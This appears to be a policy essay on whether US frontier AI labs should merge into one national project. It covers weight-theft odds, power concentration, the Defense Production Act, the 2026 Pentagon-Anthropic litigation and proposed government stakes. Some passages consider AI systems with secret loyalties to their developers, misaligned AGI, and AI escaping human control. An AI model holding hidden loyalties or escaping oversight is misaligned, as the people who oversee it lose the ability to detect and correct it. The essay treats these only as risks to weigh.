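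If each employee independently had a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% with 300 employees and 63% with 1,000. A well-run project wouldn't give all 1,000 people access to the weights, and if only 100 had access, the chance would fall to about 10%. So the number of people with access probably matters more than the number of staff. A merger makes strict limits on access easier to impose but doesn't guarantee them.

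The authors gave this example in reply to a commenter who thought they were making the wrong comparison. The commenter argued that, for a fixed amount of staff and money, one project should be easier to secure because its engineers need to check one set of software libraries rather than three somewhat different ones. That seems right, and the authors' reply works only if centralising brings in many more people, which is likely in a crash programme but wouldn't follow from a merger alone.

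Another commenter used made-up odds to show why several labs could be less safe than one. In the example, a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project. With three labs, the thief might divide the effort and have a 33% chance at each, but the chance of succeeding at least once would still be about 70%. Three labs would be as safe as the single project only if the chance at each fell to about 21%.

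This calculation treats the three attempts as independent. Labs that rent from the same cloud company may share weaknesses, in which case a thief who fails at one is more likely to fail at the others, and the total risk is lower than 70%. The calculation also assumes that stealing from any one lab is as damaging as stealing from the merged project, which is roughly true if the labs have equally good models but much less true if one is well ahead.

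Hadshar and Davidson reply that several labs don't need to match the security of a single project, only to be secure enough for the risks involved. They expect that the US government could protect between two and five projects at level 4, and perhaps level 5, of a common five-level security scale, whose top levels are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The upper end of that range matches Epoch AI's count of five American developers. Hadshar and Davidson concede that they are not security experts. If the government could protect only one project, this part of their case would fail.

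In a third objection, one commenter proposed comparing a merged project with separate labs at the same level of capability rather than on the same date. A thief would then have equal reason to steal from either, so the merged project's better security would be a clear advantage. Any acceleration of AI development would be weighed separately. The authors replied that the motive to steal from the merged project would still be stronger, because the merger would show China how much the United States valued AGI.

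Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to reduce the spread of dangerous AI to small states and criminal groups than to prevent theft by China. Such groups have fewer resources than China and would more often give up in the face of better security.

### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly that a single project would have far too much power. Today, if a company hides a dangerous practice, its competitors have the expertise to notice and a reason to expose it. A merger would remove those competitors. The merged project would also be closer to the government, since a president has time to work closely with one project but not with six.

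A single project would also be worse for customers. Separate labs have to sell good models at reasonable prices or lose customers to each other, but a single project could keep its best systems for itself. One commenter objected that a monopoly would have a strong reason to sell them because it could charge so much. The authors replied that it could sell older models at a high price and use the newest to extend its lead.

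In the worst case, a small group could use this position to seize permanent control of the country. The authors are especially concerned about secret loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve its developers or some other small group. With several labs, outsiders with comparable skills would have a better chance of finding them. (Fierce competition could also give company heads an excuse to skip the checks that would catch them, as the authors note.)

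A single project might still be acceptable if someone could design strong enough limits on it. Under one proposal, the project would only pre-train models (the first and most expensive stage of training) and test them for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models and sell access to them. This would bring back some competition without letting the companies race to train ever larger models.

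Such limits might not last. Hadshar and Davidson write that the limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. A lab that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival, but if a single project stopped sharing its models, the government would have to step in, and the government might be the one that wanted to stop sharing them. This seems to me the weakest point in every design with a government chain of command, including Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board.

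Aschenbrenner has a similar fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. He worries that the head of a private lab could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, and he sees a government project as the protection against this. He and Hadshar and Davidson disagree because they assume different alternatives to a merger. He compares the government with one company that has superintelligence to itself, while they compare it with several companies that can watch each other.

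Aschenbrenner's comparison is better if one lab is bound to leave the others far behind. This could happen if AI systems took over AI research and the leading lab's advantage kept growing. Hadshar and Davidson take this danger seriously but think the government could prevent it by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute.

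They also doubt that rising costs will leave room for only one lab. Suppose training AGI costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion. Two labs that split the market equally would each take in $125 billion and make a profit. If the market were worth only $150 billion, both would lose money and one might have to leave. On this reasoning, higher costs tend to reduce the number of labs, but they leave room for just one only if the market is worth less than twice the cost of training.

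One reader thought Hadshar and Davidson's whole argument about power depended on their view of how likely AI systems are to escape human control. If escape is likely, the reader argued, it matters much less who runs the labs, and almost any human group in control would be better than none. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many of their readers put it. They replied that centralising might be a mistake even if the risk were higher, partly because it could worsen the race with China. They added that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

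### Fewer gambles or more chances to succeed

The first commenter in the LessWrong discussion made a different case for having fewer labs, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are safe AIs, and others are misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. The commenter argued that if a single misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe that well-behaved ones couldn't prevent, the world should build as few AGIs as possible.

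The commenter used a 5% chance of misalignment per AGI as an example. If each lab built one AGI and the results were independent, the chance of at least one being misaligned would be about 23% with five labs and just under 10% with two. The commenter thought that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders, since people are easy to kill or threaten, so a safe AGI that arrived a few months earlier might not help much.

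One reply was that a single careful lab could also save the rest. It might find a way to align powerful AI and share it, show convincingly that standard training methods produce dangerous systems, or develop safety practices that competitors could afford to copy. On this view, five projects of which two had solved alignment would be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. A misaligned AI with no rivals would also be more worrying than one surrounded by powerful aligned systems.

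The commenter was only partly persuaded. They estimated that a shared solution would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for good evidence of danger and 20% for better practices. Those figures assumed that the lab succeeded and that the solution became available to others. The commenter also doubted that a company would give such valuable research to its competitors.

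Both sides accept that one bad system could cause a catastrophe, and they differ mainly on how much good systems could do to stop it. One author suggested that a good lab probably helps more than a bad lab harms now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

Another problem with the urn comparison is that the number of draws doesn't depend only on the number of labs. One merged lab that trains a new and more powerful model every few months could draw as often as several slower ones. Merging reduces the number of draws only if the people in charge use their freedom from competition to make fewer of them. The argument therefore depends more on Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for when to stop training than on the merger itself.

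### How well a single project would run

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that in 1939 and 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in nuclear research funding, and that another physicist, Leo Szilard, believed official slowness had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. He expects the government to be late and clumsy with AGI too, but thinks leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse.

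A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's article argued that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, debugging and which ideas to drop. The commenter thought the best-run of several competing companies would probably make these decisions better than a single project whose managers have no rivals to be compared with, and that a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might make less progress. Hadshar and Davidson agreed that combining the labs would not necessarily speed up American development, but said they might change their minds if a merger brought together much more computing power than they had assumed.

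Others cited nuclear fusion, where research began with many small projects and later concentrated on one type of reactor, the tokamak. Some commenters blamed this for decades of slow progress, because it took money away from other designs. Another replied that fusion was simply hard and had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics. The case is suggestive, but it can't show by itself whether centralising caused the slow progress.

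The prediction that bureaucracy would slow a merged project can count for or against a merger. Hadshar and Davidson had listed bureaucracy as a reason why merging might not extend the American lead. One commenter thought slower progress was the most important consideration, which Hadshar and Davidson took as an argument for merging, since it would leave more time to make AI safe. They found this position reasonable but did not share it, because bureaucracy also slows safety research and they would rather have a competent project that deliberately puts its effort into reducing risk.

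### One project, two or six

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this and call their article a rough research note. They are more confident that nobody should be very sure a single project would be good. They also think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects, which is a reason to work on security and safeguards that would help in both cases.

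The paper lists many ways its argument could be wrong. The government might be unable to protect several labs or regulate them well, China might be unable to keep up, or someone might invent effective checks on a single project. Any one of these would strengthen the case for merging, and the paper presents each as doubtful but possible.

The later reply, which appears to be Davidson's, suggests that two projects are probably better than either one or six. This is a guess rather than the result of a model, but it fits the arguments fairly well. Going from six labs to two would remove much of the racing and leave fewer places to guard, while each lab would still have a competitor able to expose it. For today's five American developers, that would mean merging until two remained.

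## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic

Some proposals for a single American AI project would force companies to join if they refused. The obvious law to use is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which the defense secretary threatened to invoke against Anthropic in February 2026. He didn't follow through, so no court has ruled on what the Act lets the government require of an AI lab. But the Act's text and the lawsuits over what he did instead give a fairly good idea of whether the government could force labs to merge.

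Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. It had seven titles. Title II let the president requisition equipment, materials and factories for national defence in return for compensation. This would have been the natural power to use for taking over a lab, but it lapsed in 1953, along with the titles on wages and prices, labour disputes and credit. Titles I, III and VII remain.

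Most of the Act's remaining provisions have an expiry date, which Congress keeps postponing. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the latest extension ran through September 2026. On 8 October, the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). This suggests that Congress extended the Act again, but it is only indirect evidence that the compulsory powers in Title I are still in force. The rules on voluntary agreements between competitors have no expiry date.

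### Orders, money and information

Title I authorizes priority orders, including the DX rating in the 2024 recommendation. Such an order would make an AI lab fill the Pentagon's requests first whenever computing power was short, but the government could not use it to merge the lab with another. Rozenshtein calls the authority to issue these orders well established and notes that the government regularly uses it, including for software.

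Title I also gives the president two broader powers. He can make a company accept a contract, and he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for defence. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. The Trump and Biden administrations both used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Presidents have otherwise barely used it since Korea, according to research by the former military appeals judge James Baker, which Rozenshtein cites.

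The president could achieve nearly the same result as a merger by using the act's power to allocate resources. If the president ordered Amazon and Google to give OpenAI the computing power they now rent to Anthropic, Anthropic could hardly train another frontier model.

The Act makes this harder for chips than for rented computing. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military's needs could not otherwise be met without serious disruption. A president could perhaps make those findings about advanced chips, but would have a harder time explaining why defence required taking computing power from one American lab and giving it to another when both could serve the military.

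Title III covers loans, loan guarantees and purchases, and is now used mainly for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Republicans in Congress created in July 2025 without written instructions on how to spend it. The Energy Department has set aside up to $425 million of it for coal power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties now use the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence.

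Given that record, a president could probably declare AI critical to defence and pay one lab but not the others. But the entire $1 billion would cover only about a week of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing power in 2026. Congress would have to provide much more before Title III could determine which labs survived, and even then the government could only offer money, not force an owner to sell.

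Title VII lets the government demand information. Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Such reports would help officials plan a merger but would not give them any control. Title VII also lets competitors cooperate under government supervision. This power is more promising for a merger, but it does not let the government order companies to cooperate.

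### The threat of 24 February

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see what the department did with Claude nor stop it by technical means.

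In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

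On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the DPA to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

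### An existing product or a changed one

Rozenshtein published his analysis the next day. He argued that the legality of a DPA order would depend on whether Hegseth wanted the product Anthropic already made or a different one.

The more likely demand was for the existing Claude without the contract's limits. The government could argue that this was the same model, with the same weights, sold on different terms, and that the allocation power expressly covers the conditions on which a company supplies a service. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service. It offered nobody a Claude without them, so on this view the government was asking for a new product, and the Act does not clearly allow that.

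Under the regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the company does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought neither side's argument was certain to win, but that the broad allocation wording tended to favor the government. The later court record probably helps the government too, because it shows that the two limits were purely contractual, so the Pentagon could have had what it wanted without Anthropic changing the model's weights.

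Hegseth might instead have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safety behaviour. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. But Baker argues that if Congress had meant companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly, though some federal agencies take the opposite view. Courts have also become wary of sweeping powers drawn from vague statutes, and the Supreme Court had just struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

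The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to compel Apple, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant such authority. Hegseth would have had a stronger legal position, because the DPA explicitly grants powers of compulsion, while the law the FBI relied on only fills gaps in courts' procedures. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's training choices count as expression protected by free speech law. If they do, the order would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects.

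Given this uncertainty, the government might lose in court, but refusing a valid order is a crime. Rozenshtein therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. He also thought Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat changed the company's behaviour. But Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the administration dropped the DPA threat.

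### The supply chain designation in court

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Three days earlier, he had been considering declaring Anthropic essential to national security.

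The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was the measure most likely to reduce the number of American labs. Anthropic rents its computing power from Amazon and Google, which are major Pentagon contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Anthropic could have lost what it needed to operate if the ban had held. They compared the government's approach to the start of a partial nationalisation of the AI industry, in which it seizes the technology or, failing that, destroys the company. "Nationalisation" is a little loose, since the state would have owned nothing and the more likely result was one fewer frontier lab.

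Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, a 2010 law on defence purchases of sensitive information technology and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Before this, the only publicly known target of either law was a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. On 9 March Anthropic sued over the first designation in a federal district court in San Francisco and over the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

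The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the 2018 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave less weight to financial harm to one company than to the risk of judges interfering in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

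Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the department tests every new version before using it. Lin concluded that the administration was punishing the company for criticising it. She cited the DPA threat as evidence, since an order under the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential rather than dangerous. She also cited an email of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which Under Secretary of War Emil Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

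The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law on 25 September, voting two to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the opinion in detail. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it denied the government some function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no hidden way to switch Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military could not use AI "trapped in amber". They also held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

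The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because the definitions differ and the D.C. judges did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower one. Their accounts of Hegseth's motive are much harder to reconcile. Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted that the designation would fail, and it has failed under the 2010 law but not, so far, under the 2018 one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the San Francisco court also blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic. Only the exclusion of Claude from the Defense Department's own supply chain remains in effect.

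Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November, although a deal had seemed close in March.

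The September ruling may matter even if nobody tries to merge the labs. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk designation. The United States would still have five developers, but fewer might be willing to refuse a government request.

It is too early to tell whether this is happening. The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI published its own agreement for classified work and claimed three limits of its own, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein caution that the published wording may mean little more than "all lawful use". If so, the government got from one lab roughly what another had refused, because it had several suppliers.

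### An order to merge two labs

Suppose the president went much further and ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to put their staff, computing power and models under one command.

He would need legal authority that the DPA probably does not provide. Forced retraining already stretches the power to compel contracts, which covers products and services, and a merger is neither. Government lawyers might rely on the power to allocate "facilities." But if that power included taking over the company that owned the facilities, Congress would have had little reason to write a separate requisition power, Title II, in 1950, with its own conditions and a duty to pay. Reading the allocation power that way now would revive Title II more than 70 years after it lapsed.

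The president could also claim that the Constitution gives him the power in an emergency. Harry Truman tried this on 8 April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike, arguing that a stoppage would endanger troops in Korea. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Title II was still in force then, but the government had not used it because it considered the procedure too slow.

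Lawyers still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. Congress let the requisition power lapse and kept the rest of the Act, so a president who forced a merger would probably be acting against Congress's will.

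The D.C. Circuit deferred to Hegseth in a case about what the Defense Department lets into its own systems, and even Lin accepted that the department could choose its suppliers. That deference may not extend to an order to merge, which would affect a lab's dealings with everyone else. Truman lost the steel case even though it, too, arose during a war.

Congress could provide the necessary authority by passing a new law. The government has put competing companies under one command before. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and a federal agency ran them as a single system until March 1920. The companies kept their property, and the government paid them based on their earlier earnings. Sawyer's seizure of the steel mills was much less of a merger, since he left each company's president in charge of its own plants.

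Even with a new law, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation, normally market value, for any private property it took. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and model weights presumably qualify. The government can also owe compensation for taking temporary control. After it seized coal mines during the Second World War, one owner won compensation of only about $2,200 for losses under federal management.

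Buying a frontier lab could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the price would be hard to settle because a lab's value depends partly on how the government treats it. Anthropic puts its losses from the designation in the billions, so a government that designated a lab before buying it might pay less. The owners would surely argue that the court should ignore any loss of value that officials caused. If the lab were Anthropic, someone would also have to take over its $895 billion in future commitments or pay its suppliers to release it from them.

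Antitrust law would be another obstacle. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and two of the three leading American labs would have trouble arguing that a merger between them would not. The president could tell federal officials not to sue, as Bostrom suggests for AGI Corp, but state attorneys general still could, as could competitors and customers able to show that the merger harmed them. The DPA protects a company from damages and penalties for obeying a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid, but it does not clearly stop a court from blocking the merger. A law written for the merger could exempt it from antitrust law entirely.

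The staff could still leave. Title I expressly excludes employment contracts from the president's power to prioritise orders, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Sam Altman quickly returned to OpenAI in 2023 after more than 700 of its about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

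In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, their competitor. This suggests that researchers might resist a merger, though they might react differently to a national emergency or a generous offer. If enough staff left, they might found a new lab, as a group from OpenAI did with Anthropic in 2021. The merged organisation would still have the weights and the chips, but it might have trouble building the next model, and the number of labs could rise again. The government could prevent new labs from forming by controlling who gets computing power, but it would then depend again on the allocation power and be bound by its limits.

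### Voluntary agreements between competitors

Title VII of the Defense Production Act already gives labs a lawful way to work together. Companies that would normally risk an antitrust case by cooperating can sign a voluntary agreement under government supervision. They can then use the agreement as a defence in civil and criminal cases over actions they took under it.

The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. This step is fairly easy. Trump made a finding in almost those words in a memorandum to Hegseth on 11 June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* connects it with munitions. The government then consults the companies and helps them draft an agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the head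 of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the companies' meetings and keep records of them. The agreement lasts up to five years, after which the government can renew it.

Shipping companies have long had agreements of this kind to provide vessels in wartime. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up so that manufacturers and distributors could coordinate deliveries of medical supplies during the pandemic. The participants remained separate companies and kept competing for ordinary business.

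AI labs could probably use such an agreement to share information about attempts to steal model weights, or to test one another's models for dangerous abilities. They might also divide work on a specific defence system. Training one frontier model together would be much harder to justify, because the attorney general would have to find that no arrangement with less effect on competition could serve the same purpose. That would be difficult when several labs can already supply the military separately.

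The defence covers only what a company does to develop or carry out the agreement, and the company must prove that it followed the rules. It fails if the company acted in order to break antitrust law. An agreement therefore would not protect labs that used it to fix prices or stop competing for customers, and it would not transfer their shares, staff or model weights to a common owner.

The labs would also have to sign voluntarily, since the Act lets them decline. After the September ruling, though, they may worry about the consequences of declining. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a defense secretary could offer the labs a voluntary agreement, and they might sign it for fear of being treated as Anthropic was,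 even without an explicit threat.

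## Government shares and voluntary agreements in Washington in 2026

While it was fighting Anthropic in court, the Trump administration also considered friendlier ways to tie AI companies to the state. On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the government might take small stakes in the leading AI companies so that the public could share in their success. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He expected Americans to like AI more if they made money from it.

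Some of the companies had heard nothing about this. Trump said they would all discuss it at the White House the following week, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reports that nobody had scheduled a meeting and that some firms had not taken part in any talks. People in the industry guessed that Trump had got the idea from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had been suggesting it to officials for about a year.

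### OpenAI's offer of 5%

In April OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund", which would hold shares donated by AI companies and could pay the returns to citizens. Industry sources expected each company to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5%. That stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (The Next Web, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that by late September OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the same stake would be worth about $70 billion.

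OpenAI wanted other labs to give similar stakes through the same fund. The Financial Times named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, but Tom's Hardware noted that none of them had shown any sign of joining.

Anthropic seems not to have discussed a government stake. In June a person familiar with its government contacts told the Washington Examiner that the company had not had "any conversations around equity". A source told Freifeld and Alper of Reuters much the same on the day the OpenAI story appeared. Anthropic declined to comment, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* points out that the denial rests on one unnamed person. Anthropic has argued for a related policy of "capital accounts", which would give people investments of their own, starting with those whose jobs are most exposed to AI. This policy would not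 require the government to own shares in Anthropic.

No AI lab appears to have given the government any shares by early December. One obstacle is that a deal with the labs would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). When the administration took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it used an existing law that subsidises chip factories. Another obstacle, according to Semafor, is that many of these companies spend their profits and may pay no dividends for a long time. Semafor's reporter thought the government would probably never get the stakes, though companies find it hard to refuse Trump.

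A 5% stake would not have put the labs under common control. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds 26% of the company and legally controls it. Nobody has settled whether the government's shares would carry votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta.

The stake would still have changed the government's incentives. In early July the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, and Axios notes that a government with shares would have a financial interest in that decision. If OpenAI alone had donated shares, the government would also have gained by favouring it over its competitors, which would have gone some way towards making it a national champion. Equal stakes in all five American frontier developers would avoid this problem but create another, because the state would then profit from all five.

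### Bernie Sanders's plan for half of each company

Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist from Vermont, announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 2 June and published its text on 18 June. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. It was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

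The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the plan, says the companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. The meaning of "50%" therefore matters. A company with 100 shares would need to issue another 100 for the public to own half of it. If it issued only 50, the public would own a third. Sanders clearly intends half, since his article making the case is titled *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

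A seven-person commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to Newsday. The government would also get equal representation on each company's board. Columbia Gorge News reports that large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two. Google would presumably have to separate DeepMind from search and advertising.

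The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives the fund's expected size in its title. A 5% annual dividend on $7 trillion would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. It is hard to see where the companies would soon find this money, which is more than seven times Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026. The fund could sell shares to make the payments, but it would gradually lose the votes that come with them.

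Of the ideas circulating in Washington in 2026, Sanders's proposal comes closest to putting the labs under a single command. A seven-member commission would control half the votes at every large American lab. It could block almost any resolution, but it could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, and the commission could try to impose the same pause on every lab, as a single project could. The labs would still have separate staff, models and managers.

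The plan also carries some of the dangers of a single project. A president with a friendly Senate could fill the commission with loyal members, who would then have a say in what every lab builds. Other shareholders and directors could still resist, so power would be less concentrated than in a merger.

### What happens when rivals share an owner

A state with shares in several rival labs might want them to compete less. Suppose one AI lab cuts its prices and wins customers from another. Its yearly profit rises by $2 billion, while the other lab's falls by $3 billion because many customers now pay less. Someone who owned 5% of the first lab alone would gain $100 million. A government that owned 5% of both would gain $100 million on one and lose $150 million on the other, leaving it $50 million worse off than if the first lab had kept its prices the same. If it owned half of each, it would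 lose $500 million. The government might also want labs not to bid up researchers' pay, because higher salaries would reduce the profits of companies it partly owns.

Economists disagree about how much this matters. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that shared investors had made US airline tickets 3% to 7% more expensive. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone later examined the same industry and found no such effect. It is also unclear how a shareholder with a few per cent of a company would get its managers to compete less. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in 2025 without any votes or board seats, and the two companies kept competing to build the best model.

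A government has more influence than an ordinary investor with the same number of shares. It buys the labs' models, reviews them before release and can exclude a company from defence work, as it did with Anthropic. Managers might therefore listen to a government that held only 5% of the shares. But a government does not have to maximise the value of its shares, and it might well accept lower profits in return for cheaper AI or faster progress.

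In September 2008 the US government took control of two competitors, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans and turn them into securities for investors. The Treasury received the right to buy 79.9% of each. The companies were still separate more than ten years later, but their regulator had them build a common platform, issue the same kind of security from June 2019 and align the policies that affect its payments. A government that controlled competing AI labs might start with shared safety tests or a shared data centre, and could make the labs quite similar before anyone would call the result a merger.

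### Public ownership as a rescue

In August 2026, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called on the government to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors stop funding them. Such a loss of funding is at least possible. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Anthropic, however, was then heading for its first profitable quarter.

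Public ownership of a failed lab could provide the democratic control that Schneier and Sanders want, and it could also keep the number of labs from falling. Without it, a bankrupt OpenAI might sell its models and chips to Google, and its researchers would take the best offers they got.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued against government control of AI in June 2026. He has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to develop new technology unless someone can show that it would do serious harm. Thierer would presumably oppose a government that both owned a lab and decided which models companies could release.

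David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now an outside adviser, objected on more political grounds that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He wrote that America would not really win by beating China if it ended up with Chinese-style social control. According to Ma (2026), Sacks admitted that Bernie Sanders's proposal appealed even to conservatives. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, thought the supporters of nationalisation had the momentum, and he had been warning other technology executives about it for six months.

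Sacks's worry is reasonable, but it applies much more strongly to a state that owns every leading lab than to one that owns a single failed lab, whose customers and researchers could still go to private competitors. The worry also applies to privately owned labs that cannot refuse the government's demands, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made a practical concern.

Neither side of this argument is really about mergers. Past rescues show that a government can save competing companies without merging them. In 2009 the US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors and just under 10% of Chrysler. The administration had already forced out General Motors' chief executive, so it was not a passive investor. Yet the two carmakers remained competitors, and the Treasury later sold its shares in both.

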